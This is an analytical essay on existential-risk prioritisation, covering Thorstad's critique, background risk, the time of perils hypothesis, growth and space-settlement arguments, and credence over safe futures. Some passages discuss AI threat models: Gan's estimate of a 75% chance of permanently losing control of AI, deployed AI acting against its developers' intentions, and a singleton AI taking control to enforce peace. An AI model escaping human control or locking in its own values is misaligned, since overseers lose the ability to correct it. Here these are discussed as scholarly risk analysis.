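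People who escape an engineered pandemic might still die in a nuclear war a decade later. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give an example with two dangers, which people have a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it gives people a 3.6% chance of surviving both dangers rather than 3.2%. They also asked online participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such dangers. Participants sensibly gave more to the dangers that money could reduce more, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the ones people were least likely to survive.

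With realistic numbers the effect is small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each danger is above 90%. Adding a small amount to a 90% chance of survival is worth only 10% more than adding the same amount to a 99% chance. If the total risk from other dangers this century were 36% instead of 18%, the value of preventing a pandemic would fall by about a fifth. The very large losses in Thorstad's tables come from background risk in the centuries after this one.

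In his reply to Thorstad about those later centuries, Ord did not find it unreasonable for Millett and Snyder-Beattie to give humanity the lifespan of a typical species, a million years. He thought it more contentious to assume that risk stays high. If risk may fall, a million years is a modest guess, since some species have lasted far longer. But the guess depends on risk falling. At a constant biological risk of 2% per century, humanity would last only 49 more centuries on average, even with no other dangers. Lasting a million years on average would require a total risk of about one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad argues in a footnote that N and L need to be modelled together because a riskier future contains fewer lives.

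Both calculations therefore include an assumption about later centuries that evidence about this century cannot settle. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make an optimistic assumption and leave it mostly unstated. Thorstad openly assumes, as a simplification, that the total risk is the same in every century, which is pessimistic.

The 2025 reply *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even severe background risk would not matter much. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and only a 10% chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if safety were guaranteed. That reduction hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 lives, but it does matter if the future is more modest. Dividing Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 10^16 life-years by a hundred raises the cost on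 Model 1 to between $12.50 and $500, a range that includes the $100 benchmark.

### Several alarms at once

Suppose five campaigns each work on a different danger that carries a 4% risk per century, for a total of 20%. Each has a programme like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's that cuts its risk for one century at $125 per life-year. If one campaign convinces everybody that its danger is twice as great, its cost falls to $75 and the cost for each of the others rises to $150. If the other four do the same, every campaign is back at $125 and the total risk is 40%. For programmes that make lasting cuts, raising all five estimates doubles each campaign's cost from $25 to $50 per life-year.

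This is a problem mainly for a donor who believes all five campaigns and expects the dangers to continue. It also depends on how the campaigns argue. Evidence that a particular virus would be easy to build raises the estimate of one risk, but a claim that humanity is too immature to handle powerful technology raises the estimates of all of them, probably for later centuries as well. A biosecurity campaigner who makes that claim therefore raises the estimate of background risk, which weakens the case for prioritising biosecurity.

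In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, uses the danger from molecular biologists to argue against worrying about superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. He imagines 3,000 biologists who each have a one in a million chance of ending civilisation each year. The median lifespan of civilisation would then be 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of the biologists would shorten this by 28 days. If there were 30,000 biologists, adding it would shorten the median lifespan by less than seven hours. The loss shrinks with the square of the number of existing threats, much as the gain from a lasting cut in risk shrinks with the square of the total risk in Thorstad's formula.

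The result depends on the superintelligence being no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 biologists would reduce the median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 people with the necessary skills are more likely, and more immediate, than lethal software. Someone who ranked the two dangers the other way could use the same arithmetic to dismiss biosecurity.

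Campaigns may also form around overestimated risks. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* warns that ranking threats by their estimated size can greatly exaggerate the ones at the top. When estimates are very uncertain, a threat often ranks first partly because somebody has overestimated it, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The factor of 50,000 comes from a simple model and is hard to take literally, but some exaggeration seems likely. That exaggeration would make the leading campaigns look better than they are and raise the estimated background risk for all the others.

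Background risk is less of a problem for some actions. A measure that reduced every existential risk by 1% for this century, perhaps by making war between great powers less likely, would cost $25 per life-year at the same price, whatever the total risk. Success in reducing one risk can also make work on another more cost-effective. If other people's work permanently reduced the other risks from 18% to 8% per century, a lasting 1% cut in a 2% biological risk would cost $12 per life-year instead of $50.

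## Whether the danger is temporary

Someone can accept all of this arithmetic, believe that existential risk is very high this century, and still make reducing it a top priority, provided that the danger will soon pass. Many pessimists expect it to pass because they think that people have only recently become able to destroy themselves and have not yet learned to control that power, but that humanity could be safe for a very long time once they have. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils. He imagined the same story on many planets, where each civilisation discovers how to destroy itself and then either limits what its members may do or perishes.

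*High risk, low reward* shows that the time of perils hypothesis can support the astronomical value thesis only if the danger ends within a few centuries and the risk then falls to a very low level and stays there.

### The value of surviving a short danger

Suppose there are N dangerous centuries, counting this one, each with the same risk r. Afterwards the risk drops to a much lower level, the post-peril risk, and stays there. V_SAFE is the expected value of a future at that lower risk. The Simple Model's formula gives a V_SAFE of 999v if the post-peril risk is 0.1% a century and 9,999v if it is 0.01%, where v is still the value of one century.

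Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f of itself. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr, as before, but survival is now worth more. People who survive get this century and as much of the remaining dangerous period as they live through, which is worth v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r in expectation. They also have a chance of (1 − r)^(N − 1) of surviving the other dangerous centuries and reaching the safe future. Multiplying all of this by fr gives the value of the cut:

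fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) V_SAFE

The first term is always less than fv, the value of the same cut in the Simple Model. Any astronomical value has to come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. These are Thorstad's values for a 10% cut when the risk in each dangerous century is 20%, with the chance of reaching safety added:

| | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
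|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-peril risk 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Post-peril risk 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| Post-peril risk 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |
| Chance of reaching safety | 64% | 11% | 1.2% | 0.0014% |

(The paper's prose gives 160 centuries for the case with two dangerous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but its table and formula both give 16.)

Thorstad compares a dangerous weekend with a dangerous year. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and can expect a long and happy life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive until Monday. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on every day of a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have. The example is a little unfair to the pessimist, because the hypothesis is that the danger lasts several centuries, not hundreds of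 them. A danger lasting seven centuries would be more like a dangerous week, which someone facing the same daily risk would have a 21% chance of surviving.

The table also shows how low the post-peril risk has to be for the cut to be worth a lot. The 0.01% row matches Ord's estimate of natural risk, which is roughly what people would face if they removed every danger they created but did nothing about asteroids and supervolcanoes. Even then, the cut is worth at most 160v if there are two dangerous centuries. A much larger value requires protection against natural disasters too, or later centuries worth far more than this one. If every safe century were worth a million like the present one, 160v would become 160 million v.

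### When a higher estimate helps

Pessimism does not always weaken the case for reducing risk in this model. Thorstad notes that the world is worth more when the dangerous centuries are fewer and less risky, and adds that the value of reducing risk follows the same trends. That value does rise when there are fewer dangerous centuries, but it does not always rise when each one is less risky.

The risk affects the crucial factor through r(1 − r)^(N − 1). When r is higher, a 10% cut removes more percentage points of risk, but people are less likely to survive the dangerous centuries that follow. The derivative of this expression with respect to r is (1 − r)^(N − 2)(1 − Nr), so the crucial factor rises with the risk until r reaches 1/N, and then falls. The turning point is a risk of 50% per century with two dangerous centuries, 20% with five, and 5% with twenty.

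These are the values of a 10% cut this century when the post-peril risk is 0.1%:

| Dangerous centuries | Risk 2% | Risk 10% | Risk 20% | Risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 10v | 20v | 40v |
| 2 | 2v | 9v | 16v | 24v |
| 5 | 1.9v | 6.6v | 8.3v | 5.3v |
| 10 | 1.7v | 3.9v | 2.8v | 0.5v |
| 20 | 1.4v | 1.4v | 0.4v | 0.1v |

If this is the only dangerous century, doubling the estimate of its risk doubles the value of cutting that risk by a given proportion, as the usual argument for prioritisation assumes. But if there are twenty equally dangerous centuries, someone who puts the risk at 40% per century should value the same proportional cut in this century's risk less than a tenth as much as someone who puts it at 2%.

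So arguing that the risk is high does not undermine the case for reducing it when the danger is short. An advocate who expects two or three dangerous centuries strengthens the case by showing that the risk is 20% per century rather than 10%. Ord's estimate of one in six is below the point where higher estimates start to weaken the case, provided the danger lasts less than six centuries. As with biosecurity, a higher estimate for this century alone strengthens the case however long the danger lasts.

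### Other paths that risk might take

A single dangerous period followed by permanent safety is only one possibility. Muñoz Morán treats it as a special case of what he calls the great filter hypothesis, in which humanity faces one or more periods of unusually high risk, with lower risk between them. If AI is the first filter, later ones might include the death of the sun or a meeting with hostile aliens. In another of his models, risk decays exponentially as people get better at surviving.

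The following figures again express the value of a cut of one part in ten thousand for a single year as an amount of time in the present world. All the patterns start from about the same level of danger.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 53 minutes | 25 days | 36 years |
| Time of perils | 16 hours | 10,900 years | 1,720 years |
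| Two great filters | 13 hours | 8,820 years | 1,400 years |
| Exponential decay | 55 minutes | 41 days | 41 years |

A second dangerous period weakens the case for reducing existential risk surprisingly little. It lowers the value of a reduction by about 18% (the accompanying text gives about 25%), because people have a good chance of surviving the second period and much of the value comes before or after it. If the reduction lasts for 2,000 years, it is worth more with two dangerous periods than with one, since it helps people through both.

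Muñoz Morán's safe periods still carry a risk of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, which matches the worst row of Thorstad's table. At that rate, the chance of lasting another million years is about one in 10^43. Even so, reducing risk is worth much more if the danger is temporary. In a worked example, halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the present world if the danger ends after a century, compared with about two and a half years if it never ends.

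A falling risk helps the pessimist's case, but exponential decay adds almost nothing in these results because the risk falls too slowly. Suppose the risk starts at a rate equivalent to 20% a century and shrinks towards zero. If it halves every century, people have a 72% chance of never going extinct. If it halves every thousand years, the chance is 4%, and if it halves every ten thousand years, it is about one in 10^14. A gradual decline can help the pessimist's case as much as a sudden one, but only if it starts soon and continues.

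### A temporary rise or a lasting one

When Thorstad posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers disagreed about how surprising such a fall would be. Thorstad held that few quantities in nature stay at a moderate level for a long time, climb, and then drop almost to nothing permanently. Thorstad suggested that, without a specific argument for expecting that path, people would give it less than a one-in-a-million chance.

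One reader answered that the alternatives to a temporary danger are surprising too. A pessimist has already rejected the idea that risk is not high now. If risk had always been high, humanity would have been extraordinarily lucky to survive this long. That leaves the possibility that risk has risen, and this reader saw no strong reason to think a lasting rise much more likely than a temporary one.

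Another reader objected that this list leaves out most of the possibilities. Risk could rise steadily, move up and down, or wander at random. If large jumps are rare, the level after the latest jump will probably last for a while. A quick fall to a very low level is only one of many ways risk could fall. The list's author accepted much of this, but still thought that general considerations could not justify odds of many thousands to one. Very few things give anybody a one in four chance of dying in period after period. An infection usually kills the patient or clears up, and a gunshot victim who recovers is about as safe as before.

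The comparison with illness helps the pessimist more than it first appears to, because the risk would only have to return to normal. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, or about 0.01% a century. But patients recover because the infection leaves the body, and instructions for making a deadly virus are hard to remove from the world once somebody has published them. Odds taken from other kinds of risk are therefore weak evidence about whether this danger will pass, and anyone defending the hypothesis that it will needs to explain what would bring the risk down.

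### Growing wisdom

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because it had become powerful without becoming equally wise, and Ord agrees. If humanity becomes wise enough to match its power, the danger should end.

Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what this wisdom consists of, why people should expect a dramatic increase in it, or how it would reduce the risk enough. The risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20% a century to 0.1%, and 2,000-fold to reach 0.01%. Bostrom has suggested that prejudice may recede and that people may get used to thinking about global risks, but he attributes this hope to an optimist, and such familiar trends seem too weak to reduce the risk that much.

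Ord's version is more ambitious. He compares humanity to a young person who could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity as a whole might become more patient through better institutions, even if individuals stayed just as impatient.

Thorstad examines two of these virtues, unity and patience. Each country now considers mainly the harm that a catastrophe would do to its own people, whereas a united world would consider the harm to everyone. But for a country with 5% of the world's population, unity would multiply the number of people it considers by only 20. To make policy more patient, some countries have set up citizens' assemblies or appointed commissioners to represent future generations. These have had some effect on climate policy, but voters would probably reject a government that was much more patient than they are.

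The argument about unity is weaker than it looks. The factor of 20 measures how much more a united world would care about the risk, and the risk could fall by more or less than that. Unity would also remove some of the causes of danger, since countries build many of their most destructive weapons out of fear of one another. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody has worked out how much safer greater wisdom would make the world. We can hope that wisdom will reduce the risk, but we have little reason to expect this within two or three centuries.

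### Getting rich enough to be careful

In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk could rise and then fall as economies grow, following what economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Pollution tends to rise as poor countries industrialise, but may fall as people become rich and care less about buying more goods and more about clean air. In Aschenbrenner's model, producing consumption goods raises existential risk and producing safety goods lowers it. A society that divides its resources well eventually devotes enough of them to safety to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

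*High risk, low reward* calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but raises three objections. First, pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered diseases, and these dangers grow with technology, not with consumption. Second, safety research can be dangerous. A technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it, and Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Third, the result assumes that society makes the best possible choices. In practice, every country benefits from a safer world whoever pays for it, so each would rather let others pay.

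Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper rebuilds the model with technology as the source of the risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the new version withstands Thorstad's criticism of the old one. In it, technology A grows at a constant rate. Society chooses a number x between 0 and 1, which is the share of its possible consumption that it actually enjoys. It gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for precautions or by banning risky products. The chance of catastrophe per unit of time is

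δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and α and β are positive numbers. If x stays the same, the risk rises for ever as technology advances. But the model assumes that β is larger than α, which means that a society could hold its consumption steady, spend all further growth on safety, and become steadily safer.

While people are poor, they prefer to consume everything they can, so x is 1 and the risk rises. As they grow richer, they have more to lose and additional consumption matters less to them, so they begin to sacrifice some consumption and the risk starts to fall. It falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the last. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the end.

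This result holds even if nobody cares much about the distant future. In the main example, the planner discounts the future at 2% a year, an ordinary rate in economics, and still chooses enough safety. That answers part of Thorstad's third objection, since the risk might fall even if governments neglect future generations. It doesn't answer the part about countries leaving the expense to one another, because the model has a single planner acting for everyone.

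The example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, today's risk is 0.1% a year, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a prediction. The risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, halving roughly every 170 years. By this calculation, after 500 years it would still be about 2% a century, and after a thousand years 0.3%. This decline is much slower than the sudden drop in Thorstad's table, but it is enough to make long-term survival possible because today's risk in the example is only about 10% a century and the decline never stops.

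The assumption that β exceeds α deserves more attention than the date of the peak. It means that precautions can always keep up with the growing power of technology, which is a large part of what the pessimist needs to show. Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt it because, without it, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to nothing, and the speed of growth then makes no difference. This is a sensible reason for building the model that way, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true. The model does establish that, if safety can keep up, growing wealth gives people a reason to pay for it.

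Richer societies may still not pay for safety in time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reduce or reverse their results. They cite Ord's estimate that the world spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think it leaves out a good deal of relevant spending. A commenter under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the original model, pointed out that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not go away as they get richer. A very rich country with a dangerous rival may be no more willing than a poor one to give up an advantage.

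A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping progress would leave people living with it indefinitely, without the wealth or inventions that might protect them. On this view, permanently halting progress is one of the surest ways to bring about Thorstad's world of constant risk.

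### Settling other worlds

Sagan also thought that civilisations must spread into space to survive, and Elon Musk has given the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. A single disaster could kill everyone on one planet, but it would take many separate disasters to kill everyone on dozens of planets.

Thorstad accepts that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But these natural risks are a tiny part of the danger that pessimists fear. A few colonists on Mars probably could not stop an AI that had taken control of Earth, and a group able to infect every person on Earth could probably send the disease to other planets too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but building them would take many millennia, and a pessimist cannot assume humanity will last that long.

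Rendall (2024) replies in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that not all the settlements need to survive. Some people would go into space to escape the rest of humanity, for religious or moral reasons or as a precaution against extinction. They might cut off communication entirely, which would keep out dangerous software and ideas. Distance would make attacking them difficult, and usually pointless. With enough settlements, a small minority could survive for a very long time after the others perished.

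Some commenters on Rendall's post were not persuaded. One noted that a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, so an AI capable of killing everyone on Earth could also hunt down people elsewhere in the solar system. Another doubted that early settlements could survive without advanced technology or supplies from Earth. A third, JordanStone, argued that settlement could even raise the risk. If a weapon could destroy a whole galaxy, each new colony would be another place where somebody might build it, and nobody could supervise colonies light years apart. Rendall answered that most scholars who study the balance between attack and defence think it tends to favour the defender, and that this seems especially likely over such distances.

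If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if there were also a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy them all, the total risk would be about 1%, however many more settlements were added. Rendall's argument therefore works only if some settlements are out of reach of every threat, including a hostile AI.

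Space settlement looks more useful for prolonging a safe period than for creating one. Even if people had already dealt with AI and engineered diseases, natural disasters would still limit humanity to about a million years on average, by Ord's estimate. Spreading to other worlds could remove that limit, which would make V_SAFE much larger than any value in Thorstad's table.

### Dangers that pass and dangers that recur

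Risk can fall without people becoming wiser or richer if the danger comes from something that happens only once. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which last as long as people remain in a certain condition, from transition risks, which come from moving from one condition to another. Nuclear war is a state risk because there is some chance of it every year that countries keep nuclear weapons. Creating the first AI more capable than people may be mainly a transition risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, argues that treating it as a yearly risk exaggerates the total danger. Superintelligence may turn out to be impossible, and that question is settled only once. If it is possible, people may need to survive its arrival only once.

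*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a model of advanced AI development. Step hazard comes from each increase in an AI's capabilities, and state hazard from every month that an AI with those capabilities exists. Gan takes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in a year and a half. At full speed, this scenario carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI.

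That is far more pessimistic than Thorstad's 20%, but the danger also passes much sooner. If it were the only danger this century, and the risk then fell to 0.1% a century, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth 75v. On those assumptions, someone who put the risk at 75% would have a much stronger case for prioritising its reduction than someone who put it at 20%.

However, finishing the AI would not automatically end the danger. Gan includes state hazard because an AI already in use can still act against its developers' intentions, and each further month gives it more opportunities to do so. Slowing development adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard of a given advance. Knowledge of how to make AI safe lowers both, and in Gan's model it keeps protecting people against later systems. Whether the risk from AI passes therefore depends partly on whether people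 find safety methods that keep working on later systems.

The same test applies to other reasons for thinking the risk is high. Some people argue that technology keeps giving more people more destructive power. If that is why this century is dangerous, the next should be worse, as Thorstad points out. Rivalry between armed states is also a lasting cause, at least until something ends it. Bostrom's urn of inventions, some of which could destroy civilisation, is harder to classify. People might have to survive each dangerous invention only once, but another could always follow, unless there is a limited number to discover.

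A danger can shrink even while its cause remains, if defences improve faster than weapons. A reader of Thorstad's forum post suggested that cheap detection and sterilisation could make a civilisation immune to engineered diseases, and that local production could let industry recover quickly from a war. Both are possible and would satisfy Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that safety can keep up. But nobody knows whether defences will outpace weapons in biology, where a single attacker needs to succeed only once.

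On Ord's estimates, the value of reducing a temporary danger depends heavily on the dangers that recur. He puts the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7.4% for everything else if the dangers are independent. If the danger from AI never returned but the other risks stayed at 7.4% in every century, people who survived this century could expect only 12.5 more centuries. Cutting the risk from AI by a tenth would then be worth 0.125v, slightly more than the 0.1v that the Simple Model gives for cutting all risk by a tenth. If the other risks instead fell to 0.1% after this century, the same cut in AI risk would be worth about 9.3v.

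In general, if p is the part of this century's risk that will pass and q is the part that recurs every century, cutting p by a fraction f is worth

fp(1 − q)v/q

Doubling p doubles this value, but doubling q cuts it by more than half. Evidence that the arrival of superhuman AI will be dangerous therefore strengthens the case for making it safer, while evidence that people will always be in danger from powerful technology weakens that case.

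### An AI that manages the other dangers

If the danger from AI passes and the other dangers remain, the future is still short. Many advocates hope that AI could remove those dangers too. An AI with good aims and far more ability than people might detect engineered diseases, prevent wars and stop anybody from building a hostile AI. Bostrom has described how a single entity, which he calls a singleton, might gain enough power to do this.

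Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* leaves this possibility out because, according to a footnote, it raises conceptual and empirical questions that would be hard to address in one paper. This is a large omission, because Ord and many other pessimists consider AI the greatest danger and often expect it to arrive this century. Rendall says that the argument therefore needs a major caveat. Even if Thorstad's objections to the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement are all correct, the time of perils hypothesis could still be true.

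An AI also meets two of Thorstad's conditions better than the other mechanisms do. It could arrive within decades, whereas settling the stars would take millennia, and it could reduce many risks at once, including those unrelated to AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts Thorstad's point that suppressing some risks for a while is not enough, but replies that a benign singleton might suppress all of them permanently. It considers this far from certain but not wildly unlikely, and even a modest chance of such protection could greatly affect the expected value of survival.

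For an AI to provide lasting protection, people would first have to survive its creation, which pessimists think they may well not do. The AI, or a group of AIs working together, would have to be strong enough to stop every serious threat, including rival AIs. Its aims would also have to remain good for as long as the protection is meant to last, which for an astronomical future means millions of years. If people merely keep control of their AIs, and several countries have powerful ones, existing rivalries could continue with better weapons.

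An AI that could enforce peace permanently could also make its makers' mistakes permanent, and a world that nobody can correct may be an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a related problem for the idea that growing wealth will bring safety. The Kuznets curve depends on people noticing that consumption has become dangerous and changing their priorities. If somebody fixed a powerful AI's values before that happened, the AI might underestimate the risk and never take the necessary precautions. Leaving its values open to change would avoid this mistake but make the AI's protection less certain to last.

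## Uncertainty about how dangerous later centuries will be

None of these mechanisms is certain to make humanity safe. Many defenders of prioritisation reply that their case requires only some credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. A safe future would be so valuable that even a small chance of one could account for most of the value of surviving this century.

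Suppose the risk this century is 20% and people can cut it by a tenth. If the risk drops to 0.01% a century after two dangerous centuries, the cut is worth about 160v, where v is again the value of one century. If the risk never drops, the cut is worth 0.1v. Someone with a 1% credence in the drop should average the two:

0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v

A 10% credence gives about 16v. In both cases, nearly all the value comes from an outcome the person thinks is unlikely. The chance of safety adds less than 0.1v only if the credence is below about one in 1,600.

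### A small chance of a very long future

Ord used this kind of argument in his reply to Thorstad to defend Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that humanity will last a million years. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has survived for about 500 million years. If humanity had even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long, that would add 1.25 million years to its expected future. Ord acknowledged that the nautilus may be a family of species rather than a single one, which would make the comparison a little generous.

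The forum post *The discount rate is not zero* argues that humanity can expect only another 8,200 years, because old threats linger, new ones keep appearing and dangerous technology keeps getting easier to obtain. In reply, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, put the chance of reaching a lastingly safe state above 50%, and observed that the post's argument requires a credence of more than 99% that no such state is coming. Another reader copied his comment under Thorstad's 2022 post because it applied there too. In the original discussion, Shulman also guessed that the risk in a safe state would be about one in a million per century. At that level, the 10% cut in the example would be worth 16,000v if the drop to it were certain, and 160v at a credence of 1%.

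Shulman also cited the economist Martin Weitzman's result about discount rates, the rates at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. If nobody knows which rate is correct, the effective rate over long periods approaches the lowest plausible one, because benefits discounted at higher rates shrink to almost nothing. Economists have argued about this result, since averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite answer. That dispute doesn't matter when the result is applied to extinction risk, because the overall chance of surviving to a given date is the average of the chances at each possible level of risk.

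*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives the example of the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. At that rate, humanity has less than a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the rate was at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 37%, so someone who found the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%. Averaging the rates first, to 0.055% a year, would wrongly give 0.4%.

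Survival is also evidence that the risk was low. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post compared this to basketball. If forecasters expect a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, the team was probably better than they thought, and its chance of winning the next game should be above 30% too. Similarly, if people are still alive in 80 centuries, the risk was probably lower than a pessimist now believes.

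### Danger now and safety later in the same world

The expected length of the future can rise greatly without making it more valuable to reduce risk today. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The future is worth 4v in the first case and 9,999v in the second, or about 5,000v on average. The average risk this century is about 10%, so cutting it by a tenth seems to add one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 5,000v, a gain of 50v.

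The true gain is 0.1v, because a 10% cut is worth that much in the Simple Model whichever of the two risks is correct. Another commenter under Thorstad's post passed on a friend's warning about this mistake, in which people take the size of the reduction from worlds that are always dangerous and the length of the future from worlds that are always safe.

The arguments from Weitzman's result and from the two extinction rates show that humanity may last a long time, but they don't by themselves show that reducing a high risk today is worth much. That requires the same possible world to be dangerous now and safe later. Shulman's comment describes such a world, since he expects the risk to fall within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Ord's nautilus example supports the pessimist's case only if humanity could last that long after a century as dangerous as this one.

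### Whether one credible model is enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) generalises the reply in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He argues that someone who is 99% confident in a model on which little is at stake should still act as if a great deal is at stake, provided the remaining 1% goes to a model with extremely high stakes and no equally large danger on the other side offsets it. Thorstad's working paper called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may tell against the overwhelming importance of reducing existential risk. Chappell objects that this finding is too weak to support the conclusion, and that Thorstad would have to show that the chance of lasting safety is vanishingly small.

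Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad had already accepted in a 2022 comment that even a one in a million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, give reducing existential risk astronomical value. In a footnote, *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly low credence if they sincerely think it deserves one. The disagreement is therefore about which credence is reasonable. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival and calls 0.5% too low, but describes this as a subjective judgement. In the opening example, the cut is worth about 8v at 5% and 80v at Shulman's 50%. At one in 100,000, a figure Thorstad has used for illustration, it is worth hardly more than the Simple Model's 0.1v.

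It is hard to see how to settle this. One reader offered to bet $1 against Thorstad's $2,000 that, within ten years, Thorstad would think the hypothesis more likely true than false. Another pointed out that such a change of mind might only reflect a change in intellectual fashion.

A commenter under *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* initially argued that a vanishingly small credence need not be overconfident. Suppose Anna gives the time of perils hypothesis a 10% chance and Ben gives it one in 10^20. Ben sounds far too sure of himself, but he can give a moderate estimate, such as one in 1,000, of the risk that humanity goes extinct in the 50th century from now if it lasts until then. Anna seems to need an extremely small number. The commenter later withdrew the objection, because the expected future is infinite even if the risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived.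 Anna can therefore put the risk at about one in 50 in the 50th century and one in 1,000 in the 1,000th, which doesn't sound overconfident.

That infinity matters less than it seems to, because the total grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six the next, one in seven the one after, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 4/(n + 4). The sum of these chances grows without limit, but it comes to only about 31 centuries over the next million years and about 58 over the next billion. A 10% cut in this century's risk gains a fortieth of the total, as in the growth models, which is less than 1v over a million years and about 1.5v over a billion. If value grows linearly, the same cut is worth about 1,000v over a million years. A modest, believable decline in risk is therefore not enough by itself. Anna needs either a much steeper decline or a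 great deal of growth.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued in December 2025 that a very large future adds little to the expected value only if its probability falls at least as fast as its size rises. A future with a thousand times as many people, for example, would have to be at least a thousand times less likely. Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason why probabilities should follow this rule, and thinks that even slight doubt about it is enough for the largest futures to dominate the expected value. A 0.01% chance of 10^52 happy people would be worth as much in expectation as 10^48 happy people, and a chance of infinitely many would be worth infinitely more.

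This shows that a critic can't dismiss the largest futures just by calling them improbable. However, the future has a finite expected value only if probabilities eventually fall faster than sizes rise. If the expected value is infinite, there is some chance of that infinite value whatever people do, so they can no longer use expected value to choose between projects.

### Tarsney's comparison with ordinary charity

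In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney works out how low risk in the distant future would have to be for existential risk reduction to do more good than ordinary charity. In the main example, a philanthropist has $1 million to donate. Giving it to public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, a figure Tarsney extrapolates from GiveWell's estimates. Funding research on pandemic risks instead would make civilisation very slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years.

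Tarsney counts only the research's benefits after those thousand years. From then on, what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event could cancel them at any time. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if that civilisation had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so there would have been a civilisation anyway. In the model, these events have a constant combined probability r per year. Risk in the first thousand years can follow any path, so the model is compatible with a time of perils.

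In one version, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. If p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, and Q is the number of healthy life-years the world produces each year, the expected benefit of the research is roughly

pQ/r

The research does more good than the health programmes if this is above 10,000. According to Elliott Thornley's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, that requires r to be below about 0.000000012 per year, or roughly one in a million per century. An Earth-bound civilisation would probably face more risk than that. In the other version, where humanity spreads through space and its value grows with the cube of time, the threshold is about 0.000135 per year, or 1.3% a century, which Tarsney considers towards the higher end of the plausible range.

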